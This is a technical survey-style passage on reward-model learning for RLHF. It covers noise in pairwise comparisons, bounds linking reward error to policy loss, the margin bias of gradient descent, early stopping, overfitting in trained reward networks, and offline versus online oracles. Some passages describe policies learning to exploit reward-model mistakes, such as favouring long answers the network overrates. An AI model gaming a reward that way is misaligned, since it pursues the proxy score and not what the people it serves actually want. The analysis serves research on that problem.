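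Noise in the comparisons makes it possible to estimate the size of reward differences, because an outcome with a small advantage loses more often than one with a large advantage. If the better outcome always won, the comparisons would show only the order of the outcomes. Wang and colleagues prove that the data may not determine the best policy unless the function that turns reward differences into win probabilities has a slope with a positive lower bound.

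The sigmoid's slope is 0.25 at an even match, so an error of 0.001 in probability becomes an error of 0.004 in the reward difference. At a reward difference of 5, the favorite wins 99.33% of the time and the slope is only 0.0066. Predicting 99.43% instead, which is again an error of 0.001, implies a reward difference of 5.16, an error of 0.16.

Log loss softens this effect. Let κ be the smallest slope over the permitted range of differences. A bound on squared error in probability has to be multiplied by 1/κ², or about 22,600 when differences can reach 5. If that bound is 0.001, the typical reward error could be as large as 4.8. But the likelihood argument can also bound reward errors directly, because −log B for a single pair is at least κ/8 times the squared reward error. This gives, approximately,

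average squared reward error ≤ (8·log(N/δ)/n + 4s)/κ.

A shortfall of s = 0.001 then contributes a typical reward error of at most 0.78. The bound is better because log loss penalizes an error of a given size more heavily when one answer is strongly favored.

### From rewards to a policy

Wang and colleagues trace how reward errors affect the final policy, using a preference-to-reward interface. The interface lets an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learn from comparisons, even though the algorithm needs numerical rewards. It keeps a set of reward functions that fit the answers so far. When the algorithm needs the reward of a trajectory, the interface computes the difference in reward between that trajectory and a fixed reference trajectory under each function in the set, and checks how much these differences vary.

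If the candidate reward functions nearly agree on the difference in reward between two trajectories, the interface returns that difference without consulting anyone. Otherwise, it asks people to compare the trajectories many times and converts the average result into a reward difference using the inverse sigmoid. It then discards the candidate functions that don't fit this estimate.

The guarantee requires an algorithm that still finds a near-optimal policy when every reward is off by up to some tolerance g. For small problems with H steps, g can be of order 1/H times the permitted loss. The algorithm needs no more interaction with its environment than it would with the true rewards. It needs at most on the order of d²/(κ²·g²) human comparisons, up to logarithmic factors, where d is the eluder dimension. This is roughly the number of times a learner that has fitted all earlier inputs can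 still be badly wrong about a new one.

The factor 1/κ² covers general link functions and is pessimistic for a single Bradley-Terry pair, because outcomes vary less when one option usually wins, which partly offsets the flatter slope. Estimating a reward difference to within 0.01 takes about 40,000 comparisons when the difference is near zero and about 1.5 million when it is near 5. That is about 38 times as many, whereas scaling with the squared slope would give about 1,400 times as many.

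The interface would be hard to use with neural rewards because it limits the error on every trajectory, not just on average, and needs a valid confidence set. Foster and Rakhlin noted in 2020 that a bounded eluder dimension was essentially known only for linear models, generalized linear models and classes with few possible inputs.

*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) traces how errors in standard RLHF affect the policy and compares RLHF with direct preference optimization (DPO). Its main comparison assumes that an oracle solves every optimization problem exactly. With linear rewards, d features and n comparisons, RLHF's loss from limited data is of order √(d/n)/κ, where κ is the slope, multiplied by a factor for how well the data cover the features. With 1,000 features, a million comparisons and a coverage factor of one, this is about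 0.13 when κ is 0.25 and 4.8 when κ is 0.0066. DPO's loss is of order d′/(βn), where d′ is the number of policy features and β is the temperature.

They then replace the oracle with gradient descent. For linear rewards, each full pass over the data multiplies the squared distance from the maximum-likelihood solution by at most 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. This exponential decay can be slow. With a million comparisons, the bound guarantees a thousandfold reduction only after about seven million passes. The proof relies on convexity, so it does not cover networks whose features also change during training.

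Nika and colleagues also consider a true reward that differs from a linear one by up to e on every answer. They report that this adds 2e to RLHF's loss, again with exact optimization. The figure makes sense if the fitted reward is within e of the truth everywhere, because it could be e too high for the policy's choice and e too low for the best answer. But maximum likelihood isn't guaranteed to return such a reward, so the bound appears to need a further condition.

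Suppose three answers have feature values 0, 0.1 and 1, and true rewards 0.01, 0 and 0.1. A linear reward of 0.1 times the feature is within 0.01 of the truth for each answer. If people compare only the first two answers, the first wins slightly more often, so the fitted slope is not positive. If the reference policy rarely gives the third answer, optimizing the fitted reward won't make it do so more often. The loss is about 0.09 instead of 0.02, however many comparisons people make, because the model extrapolates from two similar answers to a distant one.

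### Errors that an average hides

An average error does not show which answers the network gets wrong. Suppose 999 of 1,000 answers have a true reward of 1 and the network scores them correctly. The last has a true reward of 0, but the network scores it 2. The average squared error is 0.004, yet a system that picks the highest score always chooses that answer and loses 1 in true reward. If the same average error were spread evenly, each score would be off by 0.063, and the system would lose at most 0.13.

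A penalty for moving away from the reference policy limits this damage. If the reference policy gives all 1,000 answers equally often, a temperature of 0.25 raises the bad answer's share from 0.1% to about 5%. Lowering the temperature to 0.1, which weakens the penalty, raises the share to 96%. The reward network is the same in both cases, so we can infer little about the loss from its measured error on the original data unless we also know how strongly training pushes the policy toward high scores.

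A bound based on average error can also overstate the harm. Suppose an oracle is perfect in all but 100 of a million rounds, and has a squared error of 1 in each of those 100. Then ε is 0.0001, and the simplified bound adds about 31,600 to the total regret for ten answers. But those 100 rounds can add at most 100, because regret never exceeds 1 per round.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that the spread of the rewards also matters for policy gradient methods, which sample answers and shift probability toward the ones with higher rewards. If the current policy's likely answers all receive nearly the same reward, the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3), where V is the variance of the reward over the initial policy's answers.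 If V falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time increases tenfold.

They contrast variance with accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a reward model ranks correctly. A model can rank every pair correctly while giving the likely answers almost identical scores. In a simplified setting where each answer has its own adjustable weight, they prove that training with such a model can raise the true reward arbitrarily more slowly than training with one that ranks almost every pair incorrectly.

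Razin and colleagues ran their main experiment on Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion weights. A separate reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the true reward in place of human judgment. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers (on-policy) and answers from an existing dataset (off-policy). A sixth model kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed its scores. They normalized all the rewards to a common scale.

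| Reward used for training | Variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

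The model with perfect ranking and compressed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with on-policy accuracy, and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a few reward models, including one that Razin and colleagues designed to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so they don't show that accuracy is generally harmful.

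The compressed model doesn't by itself undermine guarantees based on squared error, because a model can rank perfectly and still have a large squared error. The comparison with the true reward is more informative because the true reward has no error of any kind. In the first couple of passes, training on some of the imperfect models still raised the true reward faster than training on it directly. With longer training, the true reward under the imperfect models leveled off sooner and sometimes fell, as the policy learned to exploit their mistakes. Models with high off-policy accuracy but low on-policy accuracy were especially prone to this.

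A second experiment trained several language models with four public reward models. The best reward model varied with the language model. The reward model with the lowest score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, produced the highest reward variance for every language model. Training with it led to the largest gains in its own reward, but not in the true reward, because it was inaccurate.

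Variance matters because policy gradient methods learn from differences in scores. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the ranking counts. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, even if its scores are close together.

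## What gradient training on preference data returns

A guarantee for approximate maximum likelihood assumes that the likelihood has a maximum. For a large reward network, it has none on most preference datasets. Gradient training can keep lowering the loss for as long as it runs, and the network's predictions keep changing as the loss falls. The predictions therefore depend on when the developer stops training and on how the optimizer moves the weights.

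### When the likelihood has no maximum

Suppose people compare two answers ten times and the first wins eight times. The likelihood is highest when the predicted win rate equals the observed one, so the fitted reward gap is ln(8/2), or about 1.39. If people compare the answers only once, the winner's observed win rate is 100%, and no finite gap produces that. A gap of 5 has a log loss of 0.0067, a gap of 10 has 0.000045, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

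A rarely compared pair can distort the fitted rewards even when other pairs are compared many times. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. People compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times and with the third only once. If the third answer wins that comparison, which happens with probability 0.27, its fitted reward is infinitely higher than the best answer's. For any number of comparisons above 500, the paper constructs a three-answer problem in which this kind of mistake occurs with probability at least 0.09. When it occurs, the fitted reward has unlimited log loss on new comparisons and ranks the wrong answer highest.

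Maximum likelihood converges to the truth if the set of pairs stays fixed and people compare each pair more and more often. Preference datasets usually grow by adding new questions instead. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, note that RLHF data typically contain a single comparison per question. Suppose a network is large enough to score every recorded winner above its loser. Doubling the weights of its last layer doubles every score gap and lowers the loss on every comparison, so no setting of the weights minimizes the loss.

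Limiting the size of the weights restores a maximum to the likelihood, which is why Zhu and colleagues (2023) search only weight vectors of bounded length. But the limit may then determine the predictions. If the largest permitted reward gap is 5, a network that can fit each comparison separately gives every recorded winner a 99.3% chance of winning.

Hong and colleagues instead penalize predictions that differ from a prior belief about the win probability. With a uniform prior and a penalty weight of 1, the best prediction after one recorded win is 2/3, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.69. With a weight of 0.1, the best prediction is 92%. Their theorem assumes that the output for each comparison can be adjusted freely, so it shows that a finite optimum exists but not that training finds it. The optimum is also the same for every pair, whether people would agree about that pair 55%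 or 95% of the time. To tell such pairs apart, a network has to combine evidence from similar questions.

### The bias towards large margins

The weights can grow forever while their direction converges. Suppose the reward is linear, and for each comparison let x be the winner's features minus the loser's, so that the reward gap is w·x for weights w. The data are separable if some w makes every gap positive. The margin of w is its smallest gap divided by the length of w. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that on separable data, gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin, even though the loss contains no term for the margin.

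This happens because comparisons with small gaps soon dominate the gradient. When a comparison's gap g is large, its contribution to the gradient is scaled by about e^(−g), so a comparison with a gap of 5 counts about 150 times as much as one with a gap of 10. If the weights double, the gaps become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to about 22,000. Training therefore widens the smallest gaps until several comparisons share the minimum gap.

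For example, suppose the data contain two comparisons, with feature differences (2, 0) and (0, 1). Their gaps are 2w₁ and w₂. Gradient descent ends up giving the second feature twice the weight of the first, which keeps the two gaps equal as they grow.

For almost every separable dataset, the weights after t steps equal ŵ·ln t plus a bounded remainder, where ŵ is the shortest vector that gives every comparison a gap of at least 1. The loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the distance from the largest-margin direction shrinks only as 1/ln t. Between a thousand and a million steps, the loss falls about a thousandfold while this distance halves. The ranking of new answers can therefore keep changing long after the training loss is negligible.

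A large margin gives some reason to expect good rankings on new data. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that standard generalization bounds improve as the margin grows. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li extended the theory in 2020 to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. They also observed margins growing in image classifiers after the networks had fitted their training data. However, the bias depends on the optimizer, and Soudry and colleagues point out that adaptive methods such as Adam have a different bias.

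Good rankings are enough for best-of-N sampling, but MinMaxDB needs accurate probabilities. After t training steps, the smallest reward gaps between recorded winners and losers are all about ln t. After a million steps, the network therefore gives the recorded loser in one of these pairs roughly a one-in-a-million chance of being preferred if the pair is compared again, ignoring constants, even if people are almost evenly divided about that pair.

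### What early stopping changes

Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) analyze noisy but separable labels in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. Their model covers Bradley-Terry comparisons with a linear reward if the feature differences are Gaussian. The features have at least as many dimensions as there are comparisons, so some weights fit every label, including those that favor the worse answer.

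The error is the average squared distance between the predicted and true win probabilities. Rescaling the probabilities to run from −1 to 1 multiplies this error by four and gives the quantity that a regression-based guarantee requires to be small. If gradient descent stops at a suitable time, the error shrinks to zero as comparisons accumulate, for every problem of this kind. If it runs forever, the error stays above a positive constant and the log loss on new data grows without limit. In a simulation with 1,000 examples in 2,000 dimensions, the errors on new data are also small at a well-chosen stopping time and grow as the model begins to fit every label.

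Fitting noisy labels can also make a model's rankings less accurate. For one class of these problems, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues prove that any linear model that fits all n training labels makes more mistakes than the true model, by at least order 1/√(ln n). Increasing n from a thousand to a million lowers this bound by only 29%. With early stopping, a polynomial number of examples is enough to make the excess error small. So the bias towards large margins does not reliably prevent these mistakes once a model has memorized noisy labels.

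The theorem's stopping rule ends training roughly when the training loss falls to the true reward's loss on the same data. Nobody knows the true reward's loss in practice, so the result describes a perfectly tuned stopping time. Developers approximate that time by ending training when the loss on held-out comparisons stops falling.

Even with perfect tuning, training may require a lot of data. Suppose the variance of the features falls as 1/i² from one direction to the next, and the true weight vector has finite length. After n comparisons, the excess log loss is then of order n^(−2/3), up to logarithmic factors, and the squared preference error is at most twice the excess log loss. Reaching the tolerance ε = 0.0001 from the earlier example of ten answers and a million rounds would take about 2.8 million comparisons, ignoring constants and logarithms.

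Weight decay has a similar effect because it adds a penalty, (λ/2)·|w|², that gives the loss a minimum at finite weights. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues compare t steps of size η with full training under a penalty λ = 1/(ηt). The two resulting weight vectors point within 45 degrees of each other, and their lengths differ by a factor of at most about 3.4. For a single comparison whose reward gap is the only weight, 1,000 steps of size 0.1 produce a gap of about 4.6, and the matching penalty, λ = 0.01, produces a gap of about 3.4. The predicted win probabilities are 99% and 97%. Both methods still depend heavily on a setting that the developer chooses.

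In the three-answer example, stopping after one step prevents the worst mistake. Zhu and colleagues show that after a single gradient step from equal rewards, each answer's reward is proportional to its score, meaning its wins minus its losses. The first answer typically has about 730 wins and 270 losses, for a score of about 460. The third scores at most 1, so the first stays on top even if it loses their only comparison. The probabilities are still wrong, because the second answer scores about −460 and the third scores 1 or −1, although their true rewards are equal.

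Zhu and colleagues' own method, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training. After each pass through the data, it moves every label part of the way towards the network's current prediction. The network learns the observed win rate for frequently compared pairs before their labels change much, but labels for rare pairs drift to one half before it has learned much from them. However, their equations for a single pair have only one resting point, where the rewards are equal and the label is one half. If the process ran long enough, it would erase the preferences too, so this method also depends on the stopping time.

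### Low training loss and a poor oracle

If the better answer wins each comparison with probability 0.75, the true model has an average log loss of 0.562. A network with a training loss of 0.10 must therefore have memorized noise.

The table shows how well a network performs if it gives every recorded winner the same probability, when people have compared each pair once. The third column gives its average loss if new people judge the same pairs, and the last column gives its squared error on the scale from −1 to 1.

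| Predicted chance of each recorded winner | Training loss | Loss on new judgments | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| 62.5% | 0.470 | 0.662 | 0.19 |
| 90.5% | 0.100 | 0.945 | 0.50 |
| 99.9% | 0.001 | 2.591 | 0.75 |
| The true probabilities | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0 |

The network with a training loss of 0.10 has twice the squared error of one that always predicts an even match.

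A smaller class of functions prevents such memorization and can make the statistical bound informative. For a linear reward with d features, fitted to n comparisons where n is much larger than d, the excess log loss is typically about d/(2n), so the squared preference error is at most about d/n. With 1,000 features, ten million comparisons would meet the tolerance of 0.0001. For a nonlinear network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each, the cruder bound for finite classes requires about 1.8 billion comparisons. But a small class may not contain the true reward, and if the network is nonlinear, gradient descent may not find the best fit. A large network is easy to fit, but its statistical bound is uninformative.

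*Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) chooses the size of the network to balance these problems. The true reward is a smooth function of a d-dimensional input, and β measures how smooth it is. A larger network approximates this function better but is more sensitive to sampling noise. With the width held fixed and the depth growing no faster than about √N, the squared reward error after N comparisons is, up to constants and logarithms, of order

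N^(−β/(d + 2β)).

For d = 10 and β = 2, the exponent is −1/7, so halving the error takes 128 times as many comparisons. Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.0001 would take 10²⁸ comparisons. For d = 1,000, halving the error would take 2⁵⁰² times as many comparisons. The theorem therefore can't explain the success of reward networks on high-dimensional language features unless the reward has more structure than smoothness.

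Luo and colleagues also show how clear preferences reduce the harm from reward errors. Their margin condition limits how often the best answer is nearly tied with a rival. The share of questions on which the best answer's win probability is within t of one half must be at most c·t^(α/(1−α)), for a constant c. This places no limit on near-ties at α = 0, while at α = 0.8 halving t reduces the permitted share by a factor of 16.

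Under this condition, the regret from choosing the answer with the highest fitted reward is at most of order (squared reward error)^(1/(3−2α)). With a squared error of 0.001, this bound is 0.1 at α = 0 and 0.007 at α = 0.8, ignoring constants. As α approaches 1, the bound becomes proportional to the squared error. The cube root at α = 0 is looser than necessary, since the earlier argument about wrong choices gives a square root without any margin condition.

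The theorem assumes that the fitted network exactly maximizes the likelihood, and the paper does not cover optimization. The theorem also requires the data to connect all the answers through enough comparisons. Its constants are finite only if reward differences are bounded, which excludes the infinite differences that a single comparison can produce.

In the paper's experiments, Luo and colleagues trained networks on 16,384 simulated comparisons with ten-dimensional inputs, using widths from 4 to 4,096 and depths from 3 to 13. Regret fell and then rose as the networks grew, although a broad range of sizes gave close to the lowest regret. When they replaced the win probabilities of some training pairs with values between 40% and 60%, regret increased with the share of pairs they changed.

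Theorems that do account for the optimizer cover simpler settings. Besides the results for linear rewards, Wu, Bartlett and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Ji and colleagues that early-stopped gradient descent is consistent for shallow networks in the lazy regime, where the features barely change during training. None of these results covers a reward network that learns its features from comparisons.

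### Errors in trained reward networks

Overfitting begins early in practice. According to Zhu and colleagues, the makers of InstructGPT found in 2022 that a reward model's test loss could rise after a single pass through the data. To study this, Zhu and colleagues took answer pairs from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness and replaced the human labels with random draws from a Bradley-Terry model, using a reward network with six billion weights to supply the true rewards. They then trained networks of 125 million, one billion and three billion weights on these labels.

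With ordinary training, the networks began to overfit after one or two passes over the data. The labels came from exactly the model that the log loss assumes, so inconsistent annotators or a wrong preference model can't explain this. With iterative data smoothing, the test loss kept falling until training converged, which is good evidence that memorized label noise causes much of the early overfitting.

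Ranking accuracy gives a rough check on the oracle's error. If a network predicts the wrong winner for a pair, its squared error on that pair is at least the square of the true preference. In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, where the true reward was known, the best reward model misranked about 24% of the pairs from an existing dataset. If people chose between those answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, that network could meet a tolerance of 0.0001 only if the typical misranked pair were nearly even, with the better answer winning about 51% of the time.

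More recent networks also make many ranking mistakes on difficult tests. Hong and colleagues report that their reward model's accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired answers, rose from 60.5% to 70.8% as they added example comparisons to its input. The examples show which criterion to apply, so part of the original error probably occurred because the input didn't specify it.

Reward models from different training runs can also score the same answer differently. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models with the same data and settings on top of a frozen copy of Google's two-billion-weight Gemma model. The variance of the ten scores for the same answer ranged from about 3 to 14 (a standard deviation of 1.7 to 3.7). They attribute such variation partly to limited data and partly to the randomness of short training runs,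 and conclude that reward models are "not reliable oracles." They cite Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) among earlier proposals to combine reward models into an ensemble.

These variances don't translate directly into preference errors, because two networks whose scores differ by a constant, however large, predict the same preferences. Disagreement about win probabilities is more informative because it sets a lower limit on the error even when the true probabilities are unknown. If two networks' predictions for a pair differ by δ on the scale from −1 to 1, their average squared error on that pair is at least δ²/4. If one predicts a 70% chance of winning and the other 80%, that minimum is 0.01, a hundred times the tolerance. To keep the error within 0.0001, the two predicted win probabilities must typically differ by no more than one percentage point. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy, since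 both networks may have made the same mistake.

A calibrated network can still give the wrong probabilities for individual pairs. A network is calibrated in the ordinary sense if the answers it gives a 75% chance of winning do win 75% of the time. Because open-source preference models may be overconfident, *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) sorts their predictions into bins and replaces each prediction with the win rate observed in its bin. This brought the predictions closer to the observed frequencies on two datasets. But if half the pairs in the 75% bin have a true win probability of 55% and the other half 95%, the bin is perfectly calibrated and the squared preference error is still 0.16.

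### Measuring the error without the true probabilities

With human judges, the lowest achievable loss is unknown, which is a severe problem when the tolerance is 0.0001. If the better answer wins 75% of the time, the lowest expected log loss is 0.562, and an oracle error of 0.0001 adds only about 0.00007. A developer would have to know the minimum to within about 0.00007 to tell from the log loss whether the network meets the tolerance.

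Agreement between annotators gives only a rough idea of this minimum. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports the average share of annotators who chose the majority answer in three human datasets. It was 63% in MultiPref (with an average of 4.0 annotators per pair), 74% in HelpSteer2 (3.5) and 84% in Reddit TL;DR (7.6).

Small panels produce majorities by chance. If people voted by tossing coins, the average majority share would be 75% for panels of three and 69% for panels of four. HelpSteer2's figure is close to what coin tosses would produce. MultiPref's is lower than four independent coin tosses would give, so it probably also reflects how the votes were processed. Only the TL;DR figure is clearly above chance, which is about 65% for panels of that size.

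Halpern and colleagues train reward models on the share of votes for each answer instead of on a single winner. When the vote is three to one, a reward gap of ln 3 between the two answers minimizes the loss, but when the vote is unanimous, there is still no finite gap that minimizes it. If four annotators each independently prefer the better answer with probability 0.75, about 32% of panels are unanimous.

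They also prove that limited panels add a constant to the measured squared error. With n annotators and a true win probability of 0.75, the constant is 0.75/n on the scale from −1 to 1. For four annotators it is about 0.19, nearly 1,900 times the tolerance of 0.0001, and reducing it to that tolerance would take 7,500 annotators per pair. The constant is the same for every network, so it doesn't change which of two networks has the lower expected error, but it makes it hard to tell from the measured error how far the better one is from the truth.

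Two independent judgments per pair are enough to remove the constant. If ŷ is the network's prediction and y₁ and y₂ are the two judgments, each 1 or −1, the average of (ŷ − y₁)(ŷ − y₂) is exactly the squared distance between ŷ and the true preference, because the noise in the two judgments cancels. But the estimate is still so noisy that, at a win probability of 0.75, reducing its standard error to 0.0001 would take about 56 million pairs, each judged by two people who had no part in the training data. A test that only had to detect an error of 0.01 would need far fewer, since 56,000 pairs would give a standard error of about 0.003.

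Researchers can collect judgments more cheaply from a language model. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) notes that most existing datasets have too few annotators per pair to estimate probabilities reliably. It uses Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce ten judgments for each of 1,000 test questions. This tests how well a network predicts another model's choices. Even with ten judgments, sampling error still adds about 0.075 to the squared preference error when the win probability is 0.75.

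If the simulated judge is a reward network with known scores, as in the overfitting experiment of Zhu and colleagues, the oracle's error can be calculated for every pair because the true probabilities are known. But those probabilities come from a neural network trained on similar data, so another network may learn them much more easily than it would learn human preferences.

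## Whether a trained network can keep up with data its own choices produce

A reward network can predict a fixed preference dataset well and still fail as an online oracle. The dueling theorem counts the network's error on each new pair before the network has trained on it, and the system chooses that pair using the network's own scores. Online gradient descent provably handles pairs chosen this way when the network is very wide, but no such theorem covers reward networks of practical size.

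### Accurate on past pairs, wrong on the next one

Suppose an answer's true reward rises by 1 for every 100 words up to 200 words, then falls by 1 for every further 100. All the recorded answers have at most 200 words, and the network has learned from them that every 100 words add 1 to the reward. It predicts every recorded pair perfectly. The system then starts to show 500-word answers, because the network scores them highest. The network gives a 500-word answer a 95% chance of beating a 200-word one, but the true chance is 5%.

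One such surprise does little harm if the network learns from it, but a long series of them can. Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated stylistic tricks, each of which makes an answer lose to a plain one 73% of the time, and the network predicts that an answer using a trick it has not yet seen will win 73% of the time. The system tries a new trick in each comparison. Even if one comparison were enough to correct the network's prediction for each trick, its squared error would be 0.85 on each of the first 1,000 comparisons, while its error on past pairs would be zero throughout.

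Foster, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Online Estimation via Offline Estimation*, define the two requirements. An offline oracle has error β if, in every round, the squared errors of its current function on all earlier inputs total at most β. The online error adds up each round's error on the next input. For a finite class F that contains the truth, least squares achieves β of order log|F| with high probability, even if the learner's choices influenced the inputs. With that influence, however, a good fit to past inputs no longer ensures accuracy on the next one.

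A learner can provably still convert offline fits into online predictions. It keeps every function in F that is consistent with all the fits so far and predicts with one of them chosen at random. Its online error is at most of order (β + 1)·log|F|. For networks with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each, log|F| is about 22,000. If β is about as large, the bound is about 490 million, so it is informative only in runs longer than that. The learner must also search all of F.

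A learner that uses only the latest fit can do far worse than one that uses the full history. Foster, Han and colleagues construct classes of N functions on N inputs for which any learner of the first kind has an online error of order N·(β + 1) in a long enough run. With N = 1,000 and β = 0, that is about 1,000, as with the stylistic tricks, compared with about 7 using the full history. Storing all the earlier fits doesn't help if the learner discards the inputs. Developers normally use only the newest reward network, so a guarantee for their systems has to rely on some further property of the network or the data.

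### Exact solvers and arbitrary data

Even a perfect offline solver does not make online learning fast in general. In *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, Hazan and Koren (2015) study a learner that chooses among N predictors with arbitrary losses between 0 and 1. The learner has a solver that finds the best predictor for any weighted collection of past rounds in a single time step. They prove that the learner still needs total time of order √N, up to logarithmic factors, to guarantee an average regret below 1/2. With independent examples, the same solver would allow learning in time of order log N. If the predictors are all the networks with 1,000 32-bit weights, log N is about 22,000 and √N is about 10^4,816.

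This lower bound assumes the predictors have no structure to exploit, so it doesn't show that reward networks are hard to train online. *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle* (2018) shows that a slightly stronger solver makes online and statistical learning computationally equivalent. But this solver returns a true minimizer, which gradient descent on a network may not find.

Regret also depends on how often the learner calls the solver. In *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*, Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026) study yes-or-no prediction on arbitrary sequences. They prove that a learner making Q calls over T rounds, where Q grows more slowly than √T, has regret of at least order T/Q, even for some very simple classes. With 20 calls in a million rounds, that is about 50,000 more mistakes than the best function in the class makes, ignoring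 constants. Their algorithm comes close to the best possible growth in T, but it needs about T^(d+1) calls. Here d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

Foster, Han and colleagues also prove a lower bound for classes that have structure. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. These are called one-way functions, and modern cryptography also requires them to exist. Under this assumption, there are classes for which an offline oracle can fit every past label exactly, yet every polynomial-time learner that relies on its fits is wrong in at least a quarter of the rounds on average.

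The result for predicting probabilities, including win probabilities, is more favorable. Any efficient online method for a class can be converted into an efficient method that uses only offline fits. The next N fits must all be accurate on the current pair, at least on average, so together they give a good estimate of its win probability, but N rounds late. The converted method simulates an outcome from this estimate and passes it to the original online method. An offline oracle can therefore replace the raw data, but the conversion still requires an efficient online method.

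### When the data stay random enough

A middle case between independent data and arbitrary data suits preference learning. Haghtalab, Han and colleagues (2022) study this case in *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning for Beyond Worst-Case Adversaries*. An opponent chooses the distribution of each input, but that distribution's density can be at most 1/σ times that of a known base distribution. With σ = 1, every input is an independent draw from the base, and a smaller σ gives the opponent more freedom.

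Their learner draws imaginary future inputs from the base distribution, gives them random labels and fits them along with the real data. This keeps its predictions from depending too heavily on the past. If the solver is exact and the loss is convex with bounded slope, the learner's regret is at most of order √(T·d/σ), up to logarithmic factors, and it calls the solver twice per round. The pseudo-dimension d measures how flexible the function class is. For yes-or-no functions, they improve the bound to √(T·d/√σ) with one call per round. They report that concurrent work by Block and colleagues (2022), *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning*, gives √(T·d)/σ for real-valued functions.

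Duels meet this condition if questions arrive independently and each has K answers. The base distribution can be a random question with a random pair from the K² possible ones. No selection rule can make any question and pair more than K² times as likely as under the base, so σ is at least 1/K². The regression regret is then of order K·√(dT), and substituting it into the dueling bound gives best-response regret of order K·d^(1/4)·T^(3/4). A full proof would need one more step, because Haghtalab and colleagues' learner randomizes its predictions after the input arrives, whereas MinMaxDB chooses the pair after the predictions are made.

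For a language model, K² is far too large for this bound to help, but a penalty for moving away from the reference policy can provide another bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the temperature is β, the best policy makes no answer more than e^(1/β) times as likely as the reference policy does. Wu and colleagues identify this bounded ratio as the reason greedy sampling needs no exploration bonus. If one answer in each pair still comes from the reference policy, the network's average squared error on the new pairs is at most e^(1/β) times its error on pairs drawn entirely from the reference policy. That factor is 55 at β = 0.25, so a moderate penalty keeps the new data close enough to the old for offline accuracy to carry over. At β = 0.05 the factor is 485 million, so a weak penalty provides almost no protection.

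### Retraining on a schedule

When questions arrive independently, a learner with numerical rewards doesn't need an online oracle. *Bypassing the Monster* (Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2020) gives an algorithm, FALCON, that divides the run into epochs, each ending at twice the round number at which the previous one ended. At the start of each epoch, FALCON fits a reward function to the past data by least squares and freezes it. It then chooses actions by the same rule as SquareCB, with a tuning constant γ that grows from epoch to epoch.

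While the function is frozen, the rule for choosing actions doesn't change. If the questions are independent, the data from one epoch are therefore an independent sample from a fixed distribution, as offline theory requires. The next epoch uses a different rule, but the two rules cannot differ too abruptly. Every action keeps some probability of being chosen, and actions with high predicted rewards keep a higher probability, so the data best cover the actions that later epochs are likely to favor.

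If the class is finite and contains the true reward function, FALCON's regret is at most of order √(K·T·log(|F|·log T)), which is essentially the best possible. FALCON needs about 20 fits in a million rounds. If the learner knows T in advance, five epochs are enough, with new fits after about 2,000, 63,000, 356,000 and 843,000 rounds. This regret bound does not contradict the lower bound of Attias and colleagues, because theirs is for arbitrary sequences.

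Later work extends the method but still uses numerical feedback. *Taming the Monster Every Context* covers large action sets and, under further assumptions, some shifts in the distribution of contexts. *Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (2026) lets an opponent choose the losses if the learner can draw independent samples of contexts and call an exact offline oracle.

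For pairwise preferences, nobody appears to have proved that about log T offline fits are enough for best-response regret of order √T. The closest result is in *Contextual Multinomial Logit Bandits with General Value Functions* (Zhang and Luo, 2024), which studies a shop that shows a customer a few items, of which the customer buys one or none. Their algorithm refits on a doubling schedule with an offline log-loss oracle, and one version achieves regret of order √T for finite and linear classes. The proof shows that a small excess log loss ensures accurate estimates of the items' values. With two items on display, the squared error in their values is at most 324 times the excess log loss. This setting differs from a duel in two ways. The customer can always decline, which Zhang and Luo assume is the most likely outcome, whereas a duel always has a winner. Regret also measures lost sales revenue,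 while in a duel it depends on the best response.

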